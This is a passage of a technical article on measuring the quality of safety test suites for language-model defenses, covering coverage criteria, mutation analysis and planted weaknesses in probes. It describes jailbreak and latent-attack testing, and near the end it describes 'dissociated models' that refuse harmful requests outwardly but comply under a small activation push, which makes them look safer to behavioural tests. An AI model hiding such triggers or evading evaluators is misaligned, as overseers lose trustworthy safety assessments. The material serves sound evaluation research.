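To check their criteria, Wei and colleagues built test suites whose relative quality they thought they knew. They enlarged a plain suite of harmful prompts with one of four additions: more harmful prompts from the same benchmark, paraphrases of prompts already in the suite, harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset, or successful jailbreaks. They argued that a good measure should rise most for the jailbreaks, less for the extra harmful prompts, and hardly at all for the paraphrases and harmless prompts.

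The experiments used three chat models of about 7 billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5) and two benchmarks. SorryBench has over 400 harmful prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic has thousands in ten categories. The table gives the change in coverage relative to the plain suite, averaged over the three models. The RACC figure averages the change over its six criteria, and the neuron-level figure averages it over five older measures.

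| Added to the plain suite | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

RACC ranks the four additions in the expected order on both benchmarks, although paraphrases on ORBench still raised it more than half as much as new prompts did. The neuron-level average rises most when harmless prompts are added. When Wei and colleagues replaced some of the harmful prompts with harmless ones, keeping the suite the same size, RACC fell by 4.90% on SorryBench while the neuron-level average rose by 16.76%. An evaluator who relied on older measures like this average could therefore raise a safety suite's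 score by making the same replacement.

Plain neuron coverage (NC) contributed almost nothing to the 21.56% average increase. It rose by 0.56%, less than RACC did, because it was already at 0.99 and had almost no room to grow. NLC rose by 8.45%. Most of the increase came from three other measures: the number of neurons that ever rank among the most active in their layer (+27.97%), the number of distinct patterns those top neurons form (+40.88%), and the number of activation clusters, where an input starts a new cluster if it lies far enough from earlier ones (+29.94%). All three increase with novelty of any kind, and a harmless prompt is novel in a suite of harmful ones. The comparison is a fair argument against using these measures for safety, but it does not show that RACC is 28 times better than neuron coverage at ignoring harmless text.

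The evidence that jailbreaks raise RACC coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts do is much weaker than the evidence that harmless prompts add little. On SorryBench, jailbreaks and ordinary harmful prompts differ by less than two percentage points in the table. When Wei and colleagues varied the settings of each criterion on Vicuna, their figures mostly contradicted their conclusion that jailbreaks consistently added more coverage than extra harmful prompts. At the default settings, jailbreaks added less in ten of the twelve combinations of criterion and benchmark. For PCC on SorryBench, jailbreaks added 1.60% and ordinary harmful prompts added 9.80%.

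Results that should match also vary between experiments. For Vicuna on SorryBench with default settings, the reported gain from harmless prompts is 0.22% in one experiment, 1.00% in another and 5.01% in a third. Different random samples of prompts may explain this, but the spread is large compared with many of the effects discussed. Anyone using RACC to choose between two suites should repeat the calculation with several calibration samples and disregard differences of a few percent.

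Kim and colleagues object to this style of validation, in which researchers decide in advance which suite should score higher. They were criticizing Yuan and colleagues' tests of NLC on image classifiers, which assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than images altered slightly without changing the classifier's answer. To check this assumption, Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of a classifier. The ordinary images killed 44 of them and the altered images killed 46. Kim and colleagues accept a preset order only when each suite contains the one before it. Wei and colleagues' plain suite is part of each enlarged one, but the suite with jailbreaks does not contain the suite with extra harmful prompts, so the order of those two remains an assumption.

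### Whether the validation is circular

The calibration set determines what RACC counts as safety. Wei and colleagues drew it from the same benchmark as the test suites, but made sure that no prompt appeared in both. The 64 directions still reflect that benchmark's topics and style, whereas the harmless prompts came from a different dataset. This difference may partly explain why RACC appears insensitive to harmless text.

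Harmless prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones would be a harder test, and one example suggests that RACC might do badly on it. The prompt that covered the most concept pairs on Vicuna asked the model to explain how it protects user data from hackers. It passed the threshold on 24 concepts at once, and so covered 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs, or nearly 14%. The question is harmless, but it appears in a benchmark of toxic prompts, so the evaluation treated it as a valuable safety test.

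Wei and colleagues also tested how much RACC's scores depend on the categories used to calibrate it. They divided ORBench's ten categories into five pairs, calibrated RACC on one pair at a time, and scored three suites of 100 harmful prompts, each drawn from two categories. Compared with a suite from both calibration categories, a suite with only one of them scored 10.13% lower on average, and a suite with neither scored 25.10% lower. The researchers count this in RACC's favor because it shows that the measure responds to particular kinds of harm rather than to harmful text in general.

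It also means an evaluator can get a lower score for testing the right thing. Suppose the calibration set covers fraud and harassment but leaves out weapons. A suite that tests weapons thoroughly will tend to score lower than one that tests fraud again. If the suite leaves out weapons too, it may get an excellent score, and the calculation won't reveal the gap.

This circularity is harmless if the calibration set comes from a source other than the test suite. The calibration set then serves as the specification *s* in the function C(p, s, t). The evaluator, or ideally someone else, should build it from the harmful goals listed in the written claim before anyone chooses test prompts. To estimate roughly how visible a forgotten category would be, the evaluator can leave one listed category out of the calibration set and check how much prompts from that category add to the score.

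### Whether coverage predicts finding failures

A measure can track variety well and still fail to predict which suite will find more failures. Researchers have studied this question longest in ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate. Stricter forms of coverage predicted no better than simple ones. Much of coverage's apparent value had come from suite size, because a bigger suite runs more of the program and also has more chances to hit a fault.

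Early work on neural networks often had the same weakness. Researchers added adversarial examples (inputs altered to make the network err) to a test set, saw coverage rise, and concluded that coverage was sensitive to errors. But they had also made the test set larger. Researchers who later studied image classifiers were more skeptical. Kim and colleagues summarize several of these studies, including one in which Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage could produce less natural images and that higher coverage sometimes went with worse fault detection.

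Ren and colleagues designed their study of transformer language models to separate the two effects. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set, each with small changes to letters or words. The changes left the model's answers the same in the noise set but made them wrong in the adversarial set. In one example, the model judged whether two questions were equivalent. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. If coverage responds to errors, the adversarial set should add clearly more coverage than the noise set.

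It added 0.32% more on average. For models built like today's chatbots, adding noise raised NBC by 0.216 and adding adversarial inputs raised it by 0.221. Many differences were statistically significant, so coverage probably responds slightly to errors, but nearly all the increase came from adding new text of any kind. The original form of NLC fell in every classification test when Ren and colleagues added adversarial inputs.

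Coverage did much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a diverse set of real inputs with sets made from slightly altered copies of a few inputs, using eleven measures and settings on three models. Coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of the 33 configurations. In a second test, they compared inputs from one category with an equal number split between two categories, and the ranking was right in 30 of 33. The second result is more convincing because the first test assumes that copies of a few inputs must be less diverse. Kim and colleagues found that this assumption can fail for image classifiers. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced almost the same overall pattern of neuron values as the full test set. The pattern changed substantially only when all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images.

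A 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues appears to contradict the finding about errors, but its evidence is limited. They started with 1,500 normal queries and measured how much neuron coverage rose when they added 500 jailbreak prompts or 500 paraphrases of the normal queries, on four models ranging from 125 million to 27 billion parameters. In the attention layers, jailbreak prompts raised coverage by 15.23% on average, compared with 3.16% for paraphrases. In the feed-forward layers, however, jailbreak prompts raised it by only 2.96%. The researchers also chose the threshold that worked best for each model. Most importantly, they had no equivalent of Ren and colleagues' noise set. Jailbreak prompts tend to be long and strangely worded, and harmless prompts that were equally long and strange might have raised coverage just as much.

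Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier on the number of active neurons in each attention layer, and it distinguished jailbreaks from normal queries with 96.33% accuracy. Neuron counts evidently contain information about the kind of prompt, which is useful for building a probe. But recognizing attack prompts does not show whether a test suite would expose a weakness in the defense, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

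The best evidence for coverage comes from using it to guide a search. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered inputs by random changes, and 1,589 of them made the model fail. When they kept building on the inputs that raised NC, NBC or SNAC, the number rose to 2,045. That is 29% more failures from the same number of inputs, with about four and a half minutes of extra computation, though they describe the gain of 4.56 percentage points as slight. Using NC alone added only 15 failures.

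Wei and colleagues report something similar for RACC. They mixed successful jailbreaks with failed attempts, which made up 70% of the pool, and ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage each would add. The first half of the batches contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average under the RACC rankings and 89 under the neuron-level ranking. RACC scored between 0.66 and 0.70 and the neuron-level measures 0.56, on a scale where a random order would score about 0.5. This is better evidence than the ordering of suites, because whether an attack succeeds depends on the model's answer and not on the researchers' expectations. However, the calibration prompts still came from the same benchmark, and the models were ordinary chat models without an activation-level defense.

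Kim and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are the wrong way to judge coverage criteria. A suite made up entirely of edge cases can find many failures while leaving most normal behavior untested, so in their view it should have low coverage. A measure that gives such a suite a high score may therefore be a bad measure of coverage. They would rather test coverage criteria against a wide range of real or planted faults, including mistakes in the model's code and training settings. Planted faults are also the basis of the mutation score, the main alternative to coverage as a measure of test quality.

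Their argument is weaker for safety evaluations than for general software quality. They are concerned with functional testing, where most inputs come from ordinary users, and they explicitly say that security testing is different. A defense against misuse mainly has to handle inputs designed to cause failure. But the distinction between coverage and success still matters. An evaluator who finds one working jailbreak and rewords it 1,000 times will record a very high attack success rate but learn about only one weakness. A low coverage score would correctly show that the suite is narrow.

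### What a low score and a high score allow an evaluator to say

When a suite scores low, the evaluator can use the list of uncovered elements to write new prompts, which makes the list more useful than the percentage. For example, if no prompt in the suite falls in a certain cluster, the calibration prompts nearest that cluster's center show what kind of request is missing. Some elements may be impossible to cover, perhaps because no sensible prompt combines two particular concepts, or because only one very unusual calibration prompt reached the top interval for a concept. The evaluator can exclude such elements after a serious attempt to cover them, and should report the exclusions in the results.

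A low coverage score is not evidence that the defense is weak. It also doesn't invalidate a failure the suite has already found. If the claim is that no listed request gets real help, one confirmed counterexample refutes it, however narrow the suite.

A high score supports only the statement that the suite contains at least one prompt for nearly every element, as the calibration set and thresholds define them. The thresholds alone can change the number beyond recognition. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on Vicuna, the same plain suite had an SFC of 72% with a threshold of 3, 52% with a threshold of 5 and 20% with a threshold of 8. A coverage figure should therefore come with its settings, a comparison suite of the same size, and the gaps that remain. With invented numbers, a useful report might read:

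> We calibrated on ten prompts for each of the ten harms in the claim before choosing the tests. At layer 16, the 400 test prompts cover 58 of 64 concepts and 27 of 32 clusters. A set of 400 harmless prompts on the same subjects covers 40 concepts and 15 clusters. Three of the five clusters missing from the test set consist mostly of requests about explosives, so we added 40 prompts on that subject.

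The comparison with harmless prompts shows how much of the score any text on those subjects would have received. If the harmless set had covered 57 concepts and 26 clusters, we would learn almost nothing about the suite's value as a safety test from its own figures.

Even the best possible coverage score does not measure the strength of the attack. If an evaluator runs the same 400 prompts once with a carefully optimized latent attack and once with a bug that sets every perturbation to zero, coverage computed on the unperturbed prompts will be identical in both runs. The second run will probably produce fewer failures.

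## Mutation analysis and what its score means

Unlike coverage, mutation analysis can reveal a broken attack, because it runs the whole evaluation on defective systems. The tester plants known defects one at a time and counts how many the test suite detects. A suite that misses most of them would probably miss real defects too, so a clean result from it is weak evidence that a system has no defects.

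### The procedure

Before adapting the method to neural networks, *DeepMutation* (2018) describes how testers use it on ordinary software. That description divides by all mutants when computing the score, while the more common version leaves out the equivalent ones. With that change, the steps are:

1. Choose *mutation operators*, which are rules for making small changes, such as "replace one comparison with another" or "delete a statement".
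2. Apply each operator wherever it fits. Each application produces one mutant with one change.
3. Run the suite on the original program and drop any test that the original fails.
4. Run the remaining tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if the outcome differs from the original's.
5. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which no test could kill.
6. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number of mutants that are left. This is the mutation score.
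7. Study each survivor and write a test that kills it.

Course notes titled *Lecture 2* apply this to a function that returns the smaller of two numbers.

```
def min(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

| Version | min(2, 1) | min(1, 2) | min(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutant 1: `a > b` | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mutant 2: only `return b` | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mutant 3: `a <= b` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

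A suite containing only min(2, 1) kills mutant 1 and misses mutant 2. No test can kill mutant 3, because it takes a different branch only when the numbers are equal, and both branches then return the same value. Mutant 3 is therefore equivalent and doesn't count toward the score, which is 1/2. The suite missed mutant 2 because it lacks an input whose first number is smaller, and adding min(1, 2) raises the score to 2/2. In the program that blocked harm scores above 0.8, a nearly identical change, from `>` to `>=`, changed the behavior, so whether a mutant is equivalent depends on the program as well as the operator.

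Working through the surviving mutants is often the most useful step. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had a language model write tests for four Python programs, five times each, then gave the same model a list of the mutants that survived. The model's new tests killed 78% of these mutants on average.

A mutant can also survive because of a bad oracle, and then no new input will help. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) studied an air traffic simulator in which aircraft circle while they wait to land. One mutant lowered the aircraft's speed, which made the circuit 24% narrower. A test that allowed only 6% error still passed, because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turning function, at the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected width from published procedures instead, the tests killed eight more of the 46 mutants of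 that code. A safety evaluation could have the same flaw if the defended model judged its own answers. A defect that made the model write harmful answers might also make it rate them as harmless.

### The competent programmer and the coupling effect

Mutation tools make tiny changes, but real programs can be wrong in any way. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed the approach and justified it with two assumptions. The first is that programmers are competent, so a faulty program is usually close to a correct one. The second is the *coupling effect*: tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

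Budd, DeMillo and colleagues state the first assumption more formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let *f* be the function that a program *P* should compute, and *D* a finite set of test inputs. The traditional aim is to choose *D* so that if P(x) = f(x) for every *x* in *D*, then *P* is correct for every input. They require this only for programs that a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task could have written. This is weaker than the ideal Goodenough and Gerhart had pursued, in which the tests rule out every possible error.

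Evidence for the first assumption is mixed. "Close" could refer to a program's text or to its behavior. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* compared four fault-planting tools and found that similar code does not imply similar behavior. Some real faults are not small by either standard. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For at least 37 of them, about a tenth, the developers had to modify or rewrite the algorithm. The assumption is even harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes the weights by hand and a gap in the training data can affect millions of them at once.

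To test the coupling effect, Just and colleagues built two versions of each program that differed only in the bug fix. They also built pairs of test suites that differed only in the one test that exposed the fault. If real faults are coupled to mutants, the suite with that test should kill more mutants. It did in 362 of 480 pairs, and 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant.

That left 95 faults with no coupled mutant. Stronger or additional operators could have helped with 32, but the researchers found no suitable operator for the other 63. In one of those 63 cases, a developer had checked whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero, but a computer can overflow or underflow to zero when it multiplies two nonzero numbers. No routine small change to the corrected code would reproduce that mistake.

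The coupling was also weak in many cases. The extra test killed 28 more mutants on average when it ran code that the rest of the suite had never reached, but only two more when it reached no new code, and about 40% of the tests in that second group killed none. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, in which a mutant is coupled to a fault only if the tests that kill the mutant also detect the fault. Just and colleagues showed only that a test which exposes the fault kills some additional mutant, and a different test might kill that mutant and still miss the fault.

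### Whether a higher score means more faults found

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and compared those that detected a given real fault with those that did not. To control for coverage, they counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores. Mutation score also correlated more strongly with fault detection than statement coverage did in four of the five programs.

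The earlier study controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. Failing to control for suite size can make mutation scores look more useful than they are, as it does with coverage. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with suite size held constant. It used 231 real faults from the same five Java programs and 68 from four C programs, and sampled 10,000 suites for each fault and size. Among suites of mixed sizes, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

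The same study found that very high scores are still worth having. For each suite size, the researchers compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores to randomly chosen suites. The high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults, with an average improvement of 11% for those Java faults and 46% for those C faults. There was no significant improvement for 93 Java faults and nine C faults.

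These results are compatible because the relationship need not be linear. A few mutants can matter a great deal while the rest add noise. Half of the real faults had at least one mutant that behaved very similarly (0.9 or more on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total. An evaluator should therefore give little weight to a difference between scores of 70% and 75%. Working through the surviving mutants until almost none are left is more likely to be useful.

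Other studies disagree about how closely mutants resemble real faults. Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2018), in *Using controlled numbers of real faults and mutants*, reordered test suites to find faults sooner and found that real faults took longer to detect than mutants, which would make a mutation score too optimistic. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reviews older experiments in which mutation testing found more faults than the other adequacy criteria, although those experiments were small and did not compare every criterion in the same setting. Mutation analysis is probably the best available measure of a test suite, but its score does not estimate the share of real faults the suite would catch.

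### Equivalent, redundant and easy mutants

The score depends on which mutants the tester generates. Equivalent mutants lower it if the tester leaves them in. If a suite kills 81 of 100 mutants and ten of the survivors are equivalent, the score should be 81/90, or 90%. But no program can identify every equivalent mutant, because the problem is undecidable, and Papadakis and colleagues note that people have to do this work by hand. Just and colleagues left the equivalent mutants in, which was reasonable because they only compared suites run on the same mutants and never interpreted a score on its own.

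*Redundant* mutants usually raise the score. In the min example, an input kills mutant 2 only if its first number is smaller, and every such input also kills mutant 1. Mutant 2 therefore *subsumes* mutant 1, so mutant 1 is redundant when both are in the set. If a tool produced nine more mutants that return the larger number, as mutant 1 does, the suite containing only min(2, 1) would kill ten of 11 mutants. Its score would rise from 50% to 91%, even though it tests nothing new. If all the redundant mutants were removed, only mutant 2 would remain and the suite would score zero.

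*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), an example of current practice, used a compiler-based tool to remove equivalent and duplicate mutants, then removed subsumed ones. Testers also need to confirm that each mutant has the intended defect. *EduPluginBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational software written by AI, counts a mutant only after a separate check confirms the defect.

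Easy mutants inflate the score even when they are neither equivalent nor redundant. For example, almost any suite will kill a mutant that crashes at once. In *MILE*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024) tried to limit this inflation for defects planted in the worked examples in a language model's prompt. They grouped mutants by operator, counted the groups in which each test killed at least one mutant, and averaged that share over the tests. But six tests that each kill the mutants in a different one of six groups score only 1/6, even though together they detect every kind of defect. Adding a seventh test that kills nothing lowers the score further. Reporting a separate kill rate for each operator is simpler and safer.

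### Planting defects in neural networks

A tester can introduce a defect into a neural network in three places. The examples below come from *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which covers DeepMutation and a similar early tool, MuNN.

| Location | Examples of operators | Work per mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mislabel, remove or duplicate some examples; add noise | Train again |
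| Training program | Add or delete a layer; remove the nonlinear step after a layer | Train again |
| Trained model | Change weights, shuffle them between neurons, delete neurons | Edit the model |

Editing the trained model takes by far the least computation, but a random change to the weights does not correspond to any mistake a developer is likely to make. The tool DeepCrime starts from real mistakes instead. *DeepMetis* (2021) reports that DeepCrime's creators drew up 35 operators from a catalog of real faults in deep learning systems and other reported issues, and implemented 24 of them. All of them change the data or the training program.

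*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found that mutants made before training were significantly more realistic than those made by editing a trained model. They were more strongly coupled to real faults and behaved more like them. Among the mutants made by editing a trained model, changes to weights or neurons were more realistic than changes to whole layers. *TensorMutation* (2026) points out that researchers had carried the assumption that mutants represent real faults into deep learning without testing it.

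Realistic mutants, however, require many training runs. By default, DeepCrime trains the original model 20 times and each mutant 20 times, so one mutant for each of its 24 operators would take 24 × 20 + 20 = 500 training runs. That is manageable for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. An evaluator of an activation-level defense will usually have to edit a trained model instead, or retrain only a small part such as a probe.

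Liem found the distinction between program and tests blurred, and it is hardest to draw when a mutation changes the training data. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the objection that training data is a kind of test suite, so removing some of it changes the tests rather than the program. This objection is weaker when evaluating a finished defense, because the training data and the evaluator's tests are separate. Incomplete training data is also a realistic defect in a defense, even if the data is considered a test suite.

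### When a difference counts as a kill

With ordinary software, a single output that differs from the original program's kills a mutant. That rule fails for neural networks because two copies of the same network trained with different random seeds will disagree on some inputs, so the rule could "kill" a copy that has no planted defect. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) summarizes the usual remedy, which Jahangirova and Tonella proposed. The tester trains several copies of the original and of the mutant, and counts a kill only if the mutant's accuracy is significantly lower.

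A language model that samples its answers needs a similar rule even if nobody retrains it. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 answers from a defended model and 100 from a mutant, and finds two harmful answers from the original and nine from the mutant. The mutant seems more than four times as likely to fail. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two versions actually had the same failure rate. There are 11 harmful answers among 200, so the two-sided probability is

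p = 2 × Σₖ C(100, k) · C(100, 11 − k) / C(200, 11) ≈ 0.058,

where *k* runs from 0 to 2 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is above 0.05, so the mutant survives at the 5% level. Now suppose the evaluator collects 400 answers from each version and the rates stay the same, giving eight harmful answers and 36. The probability falls below 0.0001 and the suite kills the mutant.

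The choice of statistical test matters in the smaller sample. A chi-squared test without the usual small-sample correction gives p = 0.03 for 2 against 9, and a one-sided Fisher's test gives almost the same result, so either would count as a kill. The evaluator should therefore choose the test, the significance level and the sample size before seeing any results. Fisher's test also assumes that the answers are independent. If both versions answer the same prompts, a paired test such as McNemar's is better. Four answers to each of 100 prompts also carry less information than one answer to each of 400 prompts.

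Luck has a large effect on small samples. If the true failure rates are 2% and 9%, Fisher's test will register a kill only about half the time with 100 answers from each version, but almost always with 400. *A Probabilistic Framework* criticized Jahangirova and Tonella's rule for similar instability and proposed a probabilistic one. False kills also add up, since up to 5% of equivalent mutants will differ significantly from the original by chance.

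Sampling also makes it harder to define when a mutant is equivalent to the original. A mutant that raises the failure rate from 2% to 2.1% behaves differently, but detecting the change would take hundreds of thousands of answers. The evaluator has to decide how large an increase would matter for the written claim, then collect enough answers to detect it. Otherwise, a surviving mutant could mean that the prompts are bad, that the sample is too small, or that the defect is harmless.

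### Grading AI evaluations with mutants

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to check a benchmark for AI coding agents, which has 110 programming tasks in existing video-game projects, each with a hidden test suite. The researchers made mutants of the correct solutions to 72 of the tasks, with help from a language model, and kept the 567 that reviewers judged valid and not equivalent. The test suites killed 550 of these, or 97.0%.

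The breakdown by type of defect is more informative than the total. In 67 mutants, the planted fault affected how the game's server and the players' copies of the game stay in sync. Tests of single functions killed none of these mutants, and tests in a simplified game world killed 12%. Tests that ran a full game session killed 85%, and without them the suites would have missed most of these faults. Together, the suites killed all but two.

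La and colleagues call the 97% mutation score an upper bound, because they had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests. They also acknowledge that mutants may not resemble the mistakes that coding agents make, so they looked at real submissions. Of the 493 that passed every simpler test, 209 failed a full-session test. This is stronger evidence that full-session tests matter than any mutation score could be.

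Mutants can show that a benchmark's published results are wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix 500 real software problems. They had a language model write subtly wrong fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, then used these mutants to write stricter tests. They also added tests for code that the original suites did not cover. The stricter suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes that the benchmark had accepted from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

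Stricter tests can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues guarded against this with equivalent mutants, which still behave correctly and which most testers throw away. If a test rejects one, the test is too strict and needs loosening. Three language models voted on which mutants were equivalent, so some labels are probably wrong. The idea also applies to probes, which should not raise an alarm when a prompt's wording changes harmlessly.

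The same approach can test a language model used as a judge. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that compare a diagram of a software system with a written description and list the errors. The researchers planted one error in each of 547 diagrams, using 11 mutation operators, and tried three models with two prompts each. The judges found 82.4% of the planted errors overall. They found 97.8% of the errors that added an irrelevant property from another subject, but only 62.3% of those that removed a necessary one. Leaving out the two easiest operators lowers the simple average across operators from 80.7% to 77.2%.

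A judge can also achieve a high kill rate by flagging errors indiscriminately. GPT-5-mini found 86.6% of the planted errors and GPT-5.3-Codex found 87.1%. But when people checked the errors that the judges reported in unaltered diagrams, they upheld 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's reports and 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. An evaluator could test a harm judge by inserting one harmful instruction into each of several hundred harmless answers, and should also have it rate the original answers to count its false alarms.

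## Planting known weaknesses in a defense

Existing mutation operators for neural networks don't suit activation-level defenses well. Deleting neurons or shuffling weights harms the whole model, and no developer ships a probe with that kind of fault. The tester needs operators that imitate mistakes developers could plausibly make when building such a defense.

### Operators for probes and reshaped models

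The five operators below are proposals, not established practice. The closest tested work is *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), which plants faults in ordinary transformers and keeps only those that change performance consistently across five training seeds.

| Operator | Real flaw it imitates | How to confirm the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Train the probe without one harm category | The developer forgot a kind of misuse | The probe catches fewer held-out requests in that category |
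| Drop one of the layers the probe reads | An indexing mistake, or a cut to save computation | The probe catches fewer held-out harmful requests of some kind |
| Shift the probe's threshold | A model update has moved the scores | The catch rate or false-alarm rate changes |
| Stop the reshaping training early | The training budget was too small | Attacks used in training succeed more often |
| Reshape fewer layers | The developer guessed wrong about which layers matter | A latent attack at a skipped layer succeeds more often |

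A sixth operator could make a defense cover fewer token positions, which is the flaw that He and colleagues ran into.

Most of these mutants are easy to make. Retraining a linear probe takes little computation once the activations are on disk, and shifting a threshold takes none. A developer who saves copies of the model during reshaping training already has the stopped-early mutants. Only the mutant with fewer reshaped layers needs another full training run.

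The threshold operator has the clearest counterpart in practice. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when developers update a model but leave its probe unchanged, the old threshold no longer gives the catch rate and false-alarm rate they chose. Fine-tuning for safety moves these rates more than general fine-tuning does.

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless text follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful text follow the same curve shifted to mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless text and 75% of the harmful text. If an update lowers every score by 0.5, the same threshold catches only 57% of the harmful text, but the probe still ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one 98% of the time. An evaluation that reports only this ranking score can't detect a planted weakness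 of this kind, however many prompts it contains.

The last column of the operator table matters because a change to the defense doesn't always weaken it. A probe trained without examples of fraud may catch fraud anyway, because it learned something similar from other scams. If it catches as many held-out fraud requests as the original, within the precision required for the claim, the mutant is equivalent. The tester has an advantage over testers of ordinary software, because whoever planted the defect knows where to look for it. The prompts for this check must stay out of the test suite, or the suite will find the defect only because it includes prompts chosen to expose it.

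A suite kills a mutant when the mutant's result on the written claim is significantly worse than the original's. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which tying kills to explicit safety requirements filters out irrelevant faults.

The mutant should also be normal in every other respect. A *model organism* is a language model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that the flaw appears when it should, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its text and activations still resemble the original model's. They re-examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules. On average, these models kept 86% of the original's score for conversation quality, but only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked.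 An evaluation could flag such a model for its strange writing rather than its hidden rule.

### A worked score

In this example with invented numbers, an evaluator makes 20 mutants of a system that has both a probe and a reshaped model, and tests each part against its own claim. Direct checks show that three mutants are equivalent, which leaves 17. Suite A contains only prompts, and Suite B adds a latent attack and a wider range of wording.

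| Operator | Mutants | Equivalent | Killed by A | Killed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit a harm category | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Drop a layer from the probe | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift the threshold | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Stop reshaping early | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reshape fewer layers | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Suite A scores 8/17, or 0.47, and suite B scores 14/17, or 0.82. A is decent at finding badly trained or badly set probes but nearly useless for the reshaped model, where it kills one mutant out of six. If A reports no failures, that is some evidence about the probe but almost none about the reshaping.

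B fails to detect three of the planted weaknesses, each for a different reason. One is a probe that no longer reads layer 25. The direct check shows that this probe misses requests phrased as fiction. B has no such prompts, so the evaluator writes some.

Another mutant is a model whose reshaping stopped slightly too soon, which raises its failure rate from 2% to 4%. B tries 300 requests on each version and finds six failures in the original and 12 in the mutant, a difference that chance would produce about a fifth of the time. New kinds of prompt won't help much. The evaluator needs well over 1,000 requests for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference this small, or must decide that the difference is too small to matter for the claim.

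The third survivor is a model whose developer skipped layer 12. B attacks only layers 16 to 20 because those were the weakest in an earlier model. The evaluator can close this gap in the attack by targeting every layer.

### Models that refuse until someone pushes

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, planted a weakness much harder to see than any of these. They fine-tuned a copy of each of three small open chat models. Each copy behaves like the original on ordinary prompts and refuses harmful requests, but it complies with harmful requests when someone adds one particular vector to its activations at a middle layer. The vector's size is only 6% of the typical activation norm at that layer, and adding it to the original model has little effect. Jiang and colleagues call these copies *dissociated models* because their outward behavior no longer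 reflects how robust they are inside.

The researchers first ran tests that observe a model without changing it. On 60 direct requests for harmful help, the compliance rate fell from 2% in the original Llama 3.2 3B to 0% in the dissociated version, and from 13% to 5% for Qwen 2.5 3B. Neither version of Gemma 2 2B complied with any request. The dissociated models therefore looked slightly safer than the originals, despite the sabotage.

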